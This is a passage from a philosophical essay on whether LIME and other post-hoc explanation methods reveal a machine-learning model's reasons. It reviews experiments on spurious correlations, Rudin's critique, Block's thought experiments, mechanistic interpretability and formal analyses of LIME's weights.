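Simplicity alone does not make a distortion a useful idealisation, since a bad surrogate is simple too. The ideal gas law is useful because its predictions are roughly right within limits that physicists know, and the more complicated van der Waals equation improves on it by including the interactions it leaves out. A LIME surrogate has no such track record, because the program fits a new one for every input, so each needs its own evidence. That evidence is fairly easy to get, since the user can test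 the surrogate on more perturbed copies of the input. If its predictions differ from the model's, the comparison with the gas law gives the user no reason to trust it.

Some philosophers also deny that the false parts of an idealisation contribute to understanding. They think the false parts make a theory convenient, while the true parts provide the explanation. A defender of LIME can accept this. It may be true that sneezing raised the probability of flu but false that it adds the same amount whatever the other symptoms are, and the doctor may need only the true part. In the "not good" example, however, the sign of the weight was wrong, and that is the part a reader would rely on.

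### Conditions that recent defenders attach

Oh (2024) defends post-hoc explanations as tools for science in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*. These explanations come from analysing a model's behaviour after training. He distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it was trained on. In his notation, $f$ is the real relationship in nature, $h^*$ is the model's approximation of it, and $p^*$ is a readable approximation of the model. Critics usually compare $p^*$ with $h^*$, but Oh is mainly interested in what $p^*$ can teach a scientist about $f$.

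His example is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained networks on stained tissue and used several explanation methods to see what the networks responded to. The best network relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures than on beta cells, which produce insulin and are the usual focus in explanations of the disease. The researchers then defined measurable features, such as the distance from fat cells to the islets that contain the hormone-producing cells, and tested them statistically, allowing for age, sex and body mass index. The fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in diabetic patients.

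Oh's defence requires researchers to say where an explanation departs from the truth, which he calls "bounded factivity", and to test what the explanation suggests against data. He limits his argument to the scientific use of openly accessible models trained on labelled examples, and excludes generative models. He also concedes that he relies on a single case study and does not say how to measure whether the bounds are tight enough.

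The pancreas study gives little support to the claim that explanations reveal a model's reasons. The evidence about fat cells comes from tissue measurements, and it would hold even if the explanation of the network were wrong. An inaccurate explanation can still lead a scientist to a good hypothesis. The rejected loan applicant has no equivalent of the tissue measurements, because her question is about the model itself.

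In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) defend these explanations on practical grounds. They grant that post-hoc explanations do not replicate a system's reasoning, but argue that doctors can still gain a functional understanding of the system, which lets them anticipate how its output would change with the input. They cite an experiment in which explanations improved users' predictions. They also cite a study in which radiologists who used an AI system with heatmaps of its output were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those who used it without heatmaps. The radiologists with heatmaps were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

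That result concerns heatmaps in one medical task, and better decisions do not show that the heatmaps described the system correctly. Users' impressions are even weaker evidence. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a study of language models, participants rated how well explanations showed how the AI reached its answer, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations generated independently of that answer. Participants became worse at spotting wrong answers as the explanations became more convincing.

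Hatherley and colleagues also compare these explanations with those of human experts, which people accept even though the experts often cannot describe how they really reached a judgement. In a footnote, they imagine a manager who rejects a proposal and cites the budget, but is really worried about what the change would do to the manager's own role. They think the budget can still be a good justification, but that it can't reliably guide anyone's actions, because the manager would reject the proposal even with more money. By the standard of dependence, the budget was not the manager's reason. Likewise, a LIME explanation has to be more than a plausible justification to give the model's reasons.

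As safeguards, Hatherley and colleagues recommend that hospitals combine explanations with information about how developers built and tested the system, train clinicians to use it, and monitor it after its introduction. They add that developers can show several explanations instead of one, or make doctors record their own judgement before they see the system's. They concede that post-hoc explanations may fail to reveal when a model relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that links inputs to labels in the training data but has no real connection with the task, although finding such patterns was one of the main uses LIME's inventors intended for it.

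### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models they could interpret directly. Using 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, they trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words each model had used. LIME made 15,000 copies of each review and listed ten words. On average, its lists included more than 90 per cent of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A rival method that deleted words one at a time did much worse on the trees, because a single deletion often left the output unchanged.

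This is direct evidence that LIME can identify what a model depends on. But the score counts only how many of the words the model used were found by LIME, so a list could also include several words the model ignored and still get a perfect score. The score also doesn't test whether the weights had the right size or sign. And the test needed models simple enough to read, while people most need LIME for models that are too complex to read.

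In another experiment, simulated readers had to guess from the explanations alone which predictions were untrustworthy. The researchers marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. LIME beat three rival methods on four kinds of classifier, including random forests that took word embeddings as input. Because the experiment defines an untrustworthy prediction by what the output depends on, it is evidence that LIME finds a model's reasons only if those reasons are nothing more than what the output depends on.

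The tests with real people began with an existing fault in a widely used collection of newsgroup messages. The task was again to tell atheism from Christianity. The word "Posting", from the message headers, appears in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belong to the atheism class. A classifier can score well by learning such accidental correlations. Testing it on messages held out from training will not reveal the fault, because they contain the same correlations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same problem in image data, where validation and test sets often share the training set's spurious correlations.

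Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original messages and another on the same messages after removing many of the misleading features by hand. They collected 819 web pages on each subject to test how well the two classifiers worked on other text.

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

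Anyone who went by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each person saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for up to six messages, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The study tested each combination of explanation method and message-selection method with 100 people. Most people chose correctly in every condition, and they did best with LIME explanations of messages chosen by submodular pick.

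These readers already knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with God. This is LIME's most favourable case, because the explanation consists of words and readers need only ordinary knowledge to recognise the bad ones. They could also compare the faulty classifier with a better one. People who chose with the rival method's explanations did well too, so the result is stronger evidence for showing people which words matter than for LIME in particular.

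In a further experiment, similar recruits tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people marked words in its explanations that they thought should not count, and the program retrained a separate classifier for each person without those words. Five new people then worked on each of the ten results, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the recruits did not know those pages existed. With submodular pick, people removed an average of 200 words, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of those. The repair confirms that some of the highlighted words were damaging the classifier. But every group used LIME, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would have improved the classifier by crossing out words from a plain vocabulary list.

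In the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions.

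| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase in mentions of snow is large, and three independent evaluators judged the students' answers. But the sample was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, and there was no control group. Nearly half the students had mentioned snow before seeing any explanation, and others might have noticed it just by looking at the photographs again. The students also never judged a reliable classifier, so the fall in trust might partly reflect suspicion of any model whose workings they had just examined. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that most studies of whether correct explanations help users have measured trust, which can change without any gain in understanding. The number of students who mentioned snow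 comes closer to measuring understanding than the number who trusted the classifier.

### Faults that the user does not suspect

Later experiments examined more closely whether explanations help people find a model's faults. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto a sky background and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network also sorted pictures of empty sky from pictures of empty bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. They then measured how visually similar each method's heatmaps were to two ideal maps. On their scale, identical maps score 1 and random noise scores almost zero. LIME scored 0.59 against a map that gave all the credit to the background, and 0.88 against a version adjusted for how the method treats the same background with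 no animal in it. LIME therefore did point to the planted fault, and most of the other methods got similar scores.

The heatmaps were less useful to people. In the same work, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model. The heatmaps came from three methods that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. LIME was not among them. Across the three methods, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended the faulty model. Participants firmly rejected a model trained on mislabelled pictures, mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong.

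These participants could see the bamboo behind each dog. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder problem of checking a model without knowing what might be wrong with it. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they planted a signal in one class of training images, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal and class. They tested four gradient methods, a method that measures a model's response to concepts chosen by the user, and one that ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction.

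When the image contained a visible tag, the faulty model's gradient heatmaps usually highlighted it. All the methods did poorly on the blur. The engineer's main difficulty is that she may be looking at images without the tag, where no heatmap can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of faulty and sound models on such images. For three of the four gradient methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is fairly weak by their own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. But an engineer with only one model can't make that comparison.

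The gradient methods also highlighted the tag to some extent when Adebayo and colleagues added it to images for models that did not rely on it. The similarity between these heatmaps and a map that highlighted only the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

They then ran a study with 200 people and warned some of them that the model might rely on spurious signals. A control group saw only the model's predictions. Among people who were not warned, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 out of 5 in the control group and 3 with each kind of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only users of the concept method rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2.

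The study did not include LIME, but Adebayo and colleagues mention the husky test as a reason for optimism about explanation methods. They say LIME exposed an Inception network's reliance on snow, but the classifier was a logistic regression that used early features from Inception, and LIME's inventors had trained it to fail.

Some of the 2022 findings should apply to LIME, but others may not. LIME can only switch off parts that an image contains, so it cannot reveal that a model relies on a hospital tag if none of the explained images has one. Submodular pick helps only if the images it selects from include some with tags. A blur across the background is hard to isolate by greying out patches, as is the sepia tone mentioned in the original LIME paper. The finding about false alarms is less certain to apply, because LIME measures what happens when a part is removed. If covering the tag barely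 changes a sound model's output, a well-fitted surrogate should give the tag a weight near zero.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic verdict, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective against unknown spurious correlations. It notes that researchers have no agreed way to compare explanation methods, and proposes a way to score any type on this task.

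A more recent test, described in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), used models that classify the emotion in recorded speech, one of them trained on data with coughs planted in it. The explanation method scored each stretch of a recording by its importance. For the model trained with coughs, these scores located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that such explanations would expose the problem to a developer who did not know about it, but the researchers calculated the score using cough positions they already knew. In the paper's example, the explanation for the model trained on clean speech also gave the cough some importance. That may be correct, since an unfamiliar noise can affect a model that never learned to rely on it. A developer who saw only this explanation would still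 have to decide whether the training data was faulty or the cough had merely disturbed the model on that recording.

Looking inside the model does not yet solve the problem either. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge for current interpretability methods. Its examples include sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people may be able to recognise. Sparse autoencoders have shown promise with simple faults and with small or corrupted data sets, but often find nothing useful when inputs differ from the training data.

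## The case that a local surrogate describes outputs and not reasons

Critics of local surrogates can accept that LIME pointed to the snow in the photographs of wolves and still object to calling the result the model's reasons. They argue that the surrogate differs from the model, so it must misdescribe the model somewhere. They also argue that even a surrogate that made no errors would not reveal the model's reasons, because LIME uses only the model's outputs, and systems that work in different ways can give the same outputs.

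### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate. If the surrogate matched the model everywhere, she argues, nobody would need the model, because the readable surrogate could make the decisions instead. Otherwise, the surrogate is wrong about the model for some inputs. Someone who knows only that the two agree 90 per cent of the time can't tell whether a given explanation is wrong. Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

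The claim about a perfect copy is a reason to replace the model, but it doesn't show that the copy explains the model badly. The bank's 40 per cent rule matches its loan model everywhere, so the bank might as well use the rule from now on. But the applicant it refused last week still wants to know about the old model's decision, and the rule shows exactly what that decision depended on.

Rudin would approve of a bank that switched to the rule. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. She reports that a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. If a readable model does as well, using it is much better than explaining an unreadable one. This is a strong argument about which model courts should use,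 but it doesn't settle whether an explanation of COMPAS could be true.

The dilemma also applies poorly to LIME, because LIME's surrogate only has to match the model near one input, and it can do that perfectly without replacing the model. For example, the bank's model approves everyone whose income and debt are close to those of an applicant who earns €60,000 and owes €1,000. A surrogate that always outputs "approve" matches the model exactly for these applicants, but the bank still needs the model for everyone else.

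Rudin thinks the more important problem is that a surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs while using features that the model ignores. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because they show how a model's outputs vary with features, not whether the model uses those features.

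Suppose, in the bank example, that 90 per cent of applicants from one district have debts above the cut-off, compared with 10 per cent from another district of the same size. The rule "refuse everyone from the first district" then agrees with the model for 90 per cent of applicants, although the model ignores addresses. LIME can avoid this error by changing the address independently of the other columns, because the weight on the address then approaches zero with enough copies.

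Even a correct account of which features matter may leave out what the model does with them. Rudin shows two nearly identical heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". LIME would do somewhat better, since it fits signed weights for each label separately. But a large weight on the dog's muzzle doesn't show whether the network responded to its shape, its colour or the texture of the fur.

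### Is it the surrogate that gets explained?

Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues (2022) set a stricter requirement in *Greybox XAI*. They call an explanation intrinsic if it depends only on the model's own elements, parameters and operations, and on its inputs and labels. LIME's explanation is not intrinsic because it also depends on the surrogate. In their view, LIME explains the surrogate's prediction rather than the model's.

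They are right in a literal sense. For the review "not good", the surrogate's intercept and weights add up to its output of 0.25, but the model's output was 0.10, and nothing in the explanation accounts for the difference.

But the requirement is too strict as a general test of what an explanation is about. A thermometer reading depends on the thermometer, but it is still a reading of the room's temperature if the thermometer is accurate. Likewise, a weight can be a fact about the model if the model responds to the edit as the surrogate predicts. Bennetot and colleagues' criterion rules out accurate and inaccurate surrogates alike, so it can't help a user tell them apart.

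Bennetot and colleagues' own system is also only partly intrinsic. A neural network finds the parts of an object in a picture, such as ears and fur, and a logistic regression then names the object from those parts. The regression can show why those parts led to "rabbit", but Bennetot and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot show why the network detected them.

### A surrogate with a stated domain

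Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates with scientific models that hold only over a limited range. Their example is Newtonian physics. Engineers use it every day, although it fails at very small scales and GPS satellites would be too inaccurate without corrections from general relativity. People can rely on it, as they can on the ideal gas law, because they know where it stops working.

Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who separated the properties that a model is known to share with its target from those it is known not to share and those nobody has checked. Users of a surrogate need to know which of its properties fall into each group. Without this information, a surrogate can mislead them even if most of it is accurate.

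They illustrate the problem with someone who believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. Learning that it has three wings would hardly change her mind, since it could have lost one. Two wings would suggest a fly, and she would accept that it was a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. No single weight on "number of wings" describes her judgement, because the effect depends on the size of the change and on the number of legs. A limited statement can still be correct. For example, if the creature has six legs, going from four wings to two changes her answer from "bee" to "fly".

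This suggests a reply to Rudin. In worrying about the unreliable tenth, she assumes that users can't find out which cases belong to it, but for a local surrogate they sometimes can. A review of 20 different words has exactly 210 copies that lack one or two of them. A user can compare the surrogate with the model on all 210 and note the largest error. If it is 0.03, the user knows that the surrogate is within 0.03 of the model for any edit that removes one or two words. This result doesn't cover other edits, for which the surrogate may be a useful idealisation or a bad one.

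LIME's standard output contains no such statement. It includes $R^2$, which summarises the fit over all the copies but doesn't show where the errors are. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that the field generally avoids testing its approximations or describing where they hold. They think surrogates can be extremely useful to experts who know the limits, but doubt their value for lay people affected by a decision. Rudin's argument therefore counts against surrogates that people use without checking, which may be most of them in practice.

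### Two programs that add

Even a surrogate that passed every check would still be open to the argument from identical behaviour. LIME's explanation depends on the altered copies, their weights, the model's output for each copy, and the settings of the fit, so the model affects the explanation only through its outputs. Suppose two models satisfy $f_1(z) = f_2(z)$ for every copy $z$, and LIME explains both with the same settings and random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. LIME then makes the same copies and builds the same table in both runs, and because it computes the surrogate from that table alone, the two explanations are identical. With different seeds they might differ slightly, but so would two explanations of a single model.

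Two programs can produce the same sums by different methods. Suppose each adds two whole numbers from 0 to 3, written as two binary digits, so that 3 is 11 and 1 is 01. One program looks up the answer in a table with a row for each of the 16 possible pairs. The other adds from right to left with a carry, the way children learn to. For 11 + 01, it adds the right-hand digits, gets 10, writes 0 and carries 1. It then adds the left-hand digits and the carry, gets 10 again, and writes it in front of the 0. The result is 100, which is 4.

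Now let LIME explain the output for 3 + 3, with all four digits equal to 1. Switching a digit off turns it into 0, so the copies cover all 16 pairs. Call the digits of the first number $a_1 a_0$ and those of the second $b_1 b_0$. An ordinary least-squares fit gives

$$g = 2a_1 + a_0 + 2b_1 + b_0,$$

with an intercept of zero. The surrogate is right for every pair, so $R^2$ is 1. It makes both programs superfluous, as Rudin said a perfect copy would. Yet it describes neither of them, since one looks up rows and the other carries digits, and neither multiplies anything by 2.

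If the user asks instead about the middle digit of the three-digit answer, the surrogate is useless. That digit is 1 for half of the 16 pairs, and turning on any one input digit raises it as often as it lowers it. If all pairs count equally, every weight is zero and so is $R^2$. Both programs again give the same result.

The two programs behave differently when something inside them changes. If a fault erases one row of the table, one sum goes wrong. If a fault holds the carry from the right-hand digits at 0, the carrying program gets four sums wrong, those in which both right-hand digits are 1, and each result is too small by 2. The carrying program can also handle longer numbers by repeating the same step, while a table for two 32-digit binary numbers needs $2^{64}$ rows, or about 18 billion billion. An engineer who has to repair or extend a program needs to know which of the two she has,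 and she can't find that out from LIME.

LIME therefore gives no access to mechanism, and a claim that the program carried a 1 needs other evidence. LIME's weights still describe how the output depends on the input. Changing the left-hand digit of either number from 1 to 0 lowers the sum by 2, whichever program is running, and the weight of 2 correctly reflects this. The two programs had the same reasons for answering 6 if "reasons" means the features that the output depended on, but they had different reasons, which LIME did not show, if it means the steps that produced the answer.

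The argument also applies only when the models agree on every copy that LIME makes, including artificial ones. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, discuss a diagnostic model that might be responding to disease in a chest X-ray or to how the patient was positioned. If the two always occur together in the patients that hospitals can collect, testing on more patients won't show which one the model uses. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would, but someone has to create that case on purpose. LIME routinely creates unnatural cases. If the parts it varies separated the signs of disease from the signs of positioning, it could distinguish a model that uses disease from one that uses positioning.

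Oh and Jin are mainly concerned with a later step, the inference from the model to the world. They argue that a model could match nature on every input and still work nothing like it, because many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A scientist who wants to know how a disease works would therefore need further evidence even if she had a perfect explanation of a model that predicted perfectly.

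### Block's conversation machine

The argument from identical behaviour is older than machine-learning explanations. A well-known version is in the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which attacks the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block imagined programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and a machine that stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

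The machine can hold a sensible conversation about anything for an hour. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism. In another of his examples, a man plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant.

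Block's conclusion about intelligence is controversial. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to him, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. The case against LIME doesn't depend on that dispute, because it needs only Block's premise that different processes can produce the same behaviour, which the two adding programs already show.

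Block also warns against overstating differences in mechanism. He imagines Martians who behave just like people but whose minds work differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. Only some internal differences matter, and Block objects to his machine because its processing is so simple. The same caution applies to models. The bank's dividing and multiplying programs, for example, work differently but are equivalent for the applicant's purposes.

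Block considers an objection that gives LIME's defenders some help. On a rough estimate, his machine would need $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, but people who study actual models can more readily dismiss machines that couldn't be built. For example, a pocket calculator that correctly adds any two 32-digit binary numbers can't be using a table with 18 billion billion rows. Behaviour together with a limit on memory can therefore rule out some mechanisms. But this inference relies on the size of the system, which LIME doesn't use, and many ways of adding remain possible. Behaviour can similarly leave an agent's goals undetermined.

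### Where ignoring the mechanism is a requirement

Some researchers think an explanation should depend only on a model's input-output behavior, the property that critics complain about. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. They require an attribution method to give functionally equivalent networks identical attributions, a condition they call implementation invariance. They argue that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the input features, a definition that doesn't mention the implementation.

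They add a practical reason: a network often has more parameters than it needs, so different parameter settings can produce the same function. Training may reach a different setting depending on its random starting point. It would be strange if an explanation attributed more of the decision to the applicant's income after one run than after another, even though both networks would treat every possible applicant alike.

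Suppose a program outputs $a + b + c$, each input is 1, and a deliberately crude method splits the credit equally between the two sides of every addition. If the program adds $a$ and $b$ first, $c$ gets 1.5 of the total of 3, and the others get 0.75 each. If it adds $b$ and $c$ first, $a$ gets 1.5. The differences in credit come only from the order of the additions, so they don't show which input mattered more. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two much more sophisticated methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, also break the requirement. Both pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer, so the result can depend on how the network divides up the calculation.

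*Explaining Explanations (2020)*, which studies how pairs of inputs interact in neural networks, defends the requirement on similar grounds. It criticises a method that looks for interactions in a network's first layer, because two networks can represent the same function with very different first layers. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method (2023)* lists SHAP among the methods that meet the requirement. LIME also meets it, as long as the settings and random seed stay the same.

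Whether implementation invariance is a merit depends on the purpose of the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues say that attribution methods aim to understand a network's input-output behaviour. Given that aim, a method that responds to anything else adds noise. But the engineer who wants to know which adding program she has cannot find out from a method that satisfies the requirement, because the requirement excludes that information.

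The requirement also doesn't settle how to divide credit among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two inputs, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, compared with a baseline where both are 0. Their method, integrated gradients, moves both inputs steadily from the baseline to their actual values and adds up the effect of each small change. Since $x_1$ is smaller throughout, it gets all the credit. The Shapley rule, which SHAP uses, gives each input half. LIME also gives each a weight of 0.5 if switching an input off sets it to 0 and all four combinations count equally. All three methods meet the requirement, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer here seems "somewhat subjective". A model's input-output function therefore can't give critics a single account of the model's reasons, even if they ask only how the output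 depends on the inputs.

### Does looking inside do better?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out a neural network's algorithm by studying its activations, the numbers that its neurons pass to one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)* describes the field's aim as explaining both what information a model represents and how it transforms and combines that information from layer to layer. Researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that performs a particular task, and test their account by changing activations and watching the output. In a network that adds binary numbers, they might look for an activation that is high exactly when there is a carry. If forcing it low made the four affected sums too small by 2, that would be good evidence that the network carries rather than looking up sums in a stored table. LIME cannot run this test because it changes only the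 input.

So internal evidence can distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, but it may still fail to identify a single one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first example is XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and asked which method it used, and where in the network.

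The researchers followed two strategies from the field. In the first, they ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit. In the second, they started from a candidate algorithm and searched for neurons that matched its intermediate steps, so that changing a step always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

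The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the recipe-first one. The circuit-first strategy never produced exactly one account of a network. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of accounts, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

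These counts probably exaggerate the number of distinct accounts, since a circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra neuron can count as two. The two recipes that both passed are harder to dismiss, because they give conflicting descriptions of what the network computes to reach its answer. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one account either. The networks were tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They suggest stricter tests, such as also requiring a reason for leaving out the parts of the network that an account ignores.

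They also ask whether a unique account is necessary. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an account of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. Anyone who takes that view of circuits can hardly reject LIME just because its output fits more than one mechanism. They can still test whether the surrogate predicts what happens when someone edits the input. This test is narrower than the one for circuits, which should predict what happens when someone changes the network's activations.

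## How closely the surrogate follows the model near the input

A LIME explanation can show what an output depends on only if the surrogate follows the model near the input. This is hard to judge for a large neural network, because nobody has a correct explanation to compare with LIME's. A linear model is easier to test because its coefficients give the effect of each column, and LIME should recover them. If it can't, there is little reason to trust it on more complex models.

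### Linear models as a test

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, calculated the weights that LIME gives a linear model of tabular data when the number of perturbed copies is very large. They simplified the method a little. Their data follow a bell curve, their kernel uses the actual distance between two rows, and their surrogate keeps every column. Their formula then amounts to

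$$\beta_j = a_j\,\bigl(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}\bigr).$$

$a_j$ is the model's coefficient for column $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight LIME gives that column. The terms in the bracket are the column's kernel-weighted averages among the copies inside and outside the bin of the row being explained.

The coefficient $a_j$ is also the model's gradient in that column, so LIME's weights are proportional to the gradient, and a column the model doesn't use gets a weight of zero. This supports the claim that LIME finds what a model depends on.

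But the bracket differs between columns, so the sizes of their weights are not comparable. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ with ten columns of data. The weights were about 11.4 for $x_1$, −4.1 for $x_2$ and zero for the other eight, although a one-unit change in $x_1$ has as large an effect on the output as a one-unit change in $x_2$.

The bracket can also be zero. With a very wide kernel, the weighted copies centre on the mean of the data, and their centre moves towards the row being explained as the kernel narrows. If the kernel width puts that centre at the midpoint of the row's bin, the average inside the bin equals the average outside, and the column disappears from the explanation however large its coefficient.

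Suppose a column has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the row's value is 0.6, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.674. For the kernel $e^{-D^2/2\nu^2}$, the column's weight is zero at a width of $\nu = 0.88$ and has the wrong sign at narrower widths. In the test with $10x_1 - 10x_2$, Garreau and von Luxburg brought the weight of $x_2$ to zero by reducing the width from 1 to 0.53, while $x_1$ kept a clearly non-zero weight.

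The official software avoids this fault. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed its default settings, under which a copy's kernel weight depends only on how many of its values fall in different bins from the original's. For a linear model, the width then cancels out of the formula, but the number of bins still matters. Suppose a column's training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the row's value is 1. With four bins, the row falls between 0 and 5, where the mean is 2.5. The other three bins average about −0.8, so LIME's weight for the column is 3.3 times the coefficient. With five bins, the row falls between −2 and 2, where the mean is 0. The other four bins also average 0, so the weight is zero. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiment with ten columns, going from four bins to five likewise brought every weight close to zero.

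They also proved that two rows in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise. The bank's model refuses the applicant who earns €30,000 and owes €15,000, but it would approve someone who earns €34,000 and owes €13,000, because that debt is only 38 per cent of the income. If the bins are €25,000 to €35,000 for income and €10,000 to €20,000 for debt, and the two people are otherwise alike, LIME fits the same surrogate to both. The surrogate gives them the same output, so it can match the model's decision for only one of them.

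For non-linear models, the kernel width affects the explanation even in the official software. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied it for a smooth non-linear model of wine data, the surrogate's coefficient for one column changed sign. They recommend wide kernels and consider the default satisfactory. But under the default they describe, a perturbed copy that shares no bin with the original input still has about half the original's weight, so the fit is hardly local.

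LIME does better on linear models of text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) considers models that score each word by TF-IDF, a number that is high for words frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. LIME gives each word a weight of about 1.36 times its TF-IDF value times the model's coefficient for it. Since the factor is roughly the same for every word, the weights rank the words correctly.

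### "Not good" with a narrower kernel

The two-word review "not good" illustrates how kernel width affects LIME's explanation of a non-linear model. The model gave "positive" a probability of 0.10 for the full review, 0.30 for "not" alone, 0.90 for "good" alone and 0.50 for the empty text. When all four texts were weighted equally, LIME gave "not" a coefficient of −0.50 and "good" a coefficient of +0.10.

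Now suppose the full review counts 1, each text with one word removed counts 0.5, and the empty text counts 0.1. The best linear fit becomes

$$g = 0.90 - 0.68\,[\text{not}] - 0.08\,[\text{good}].$$

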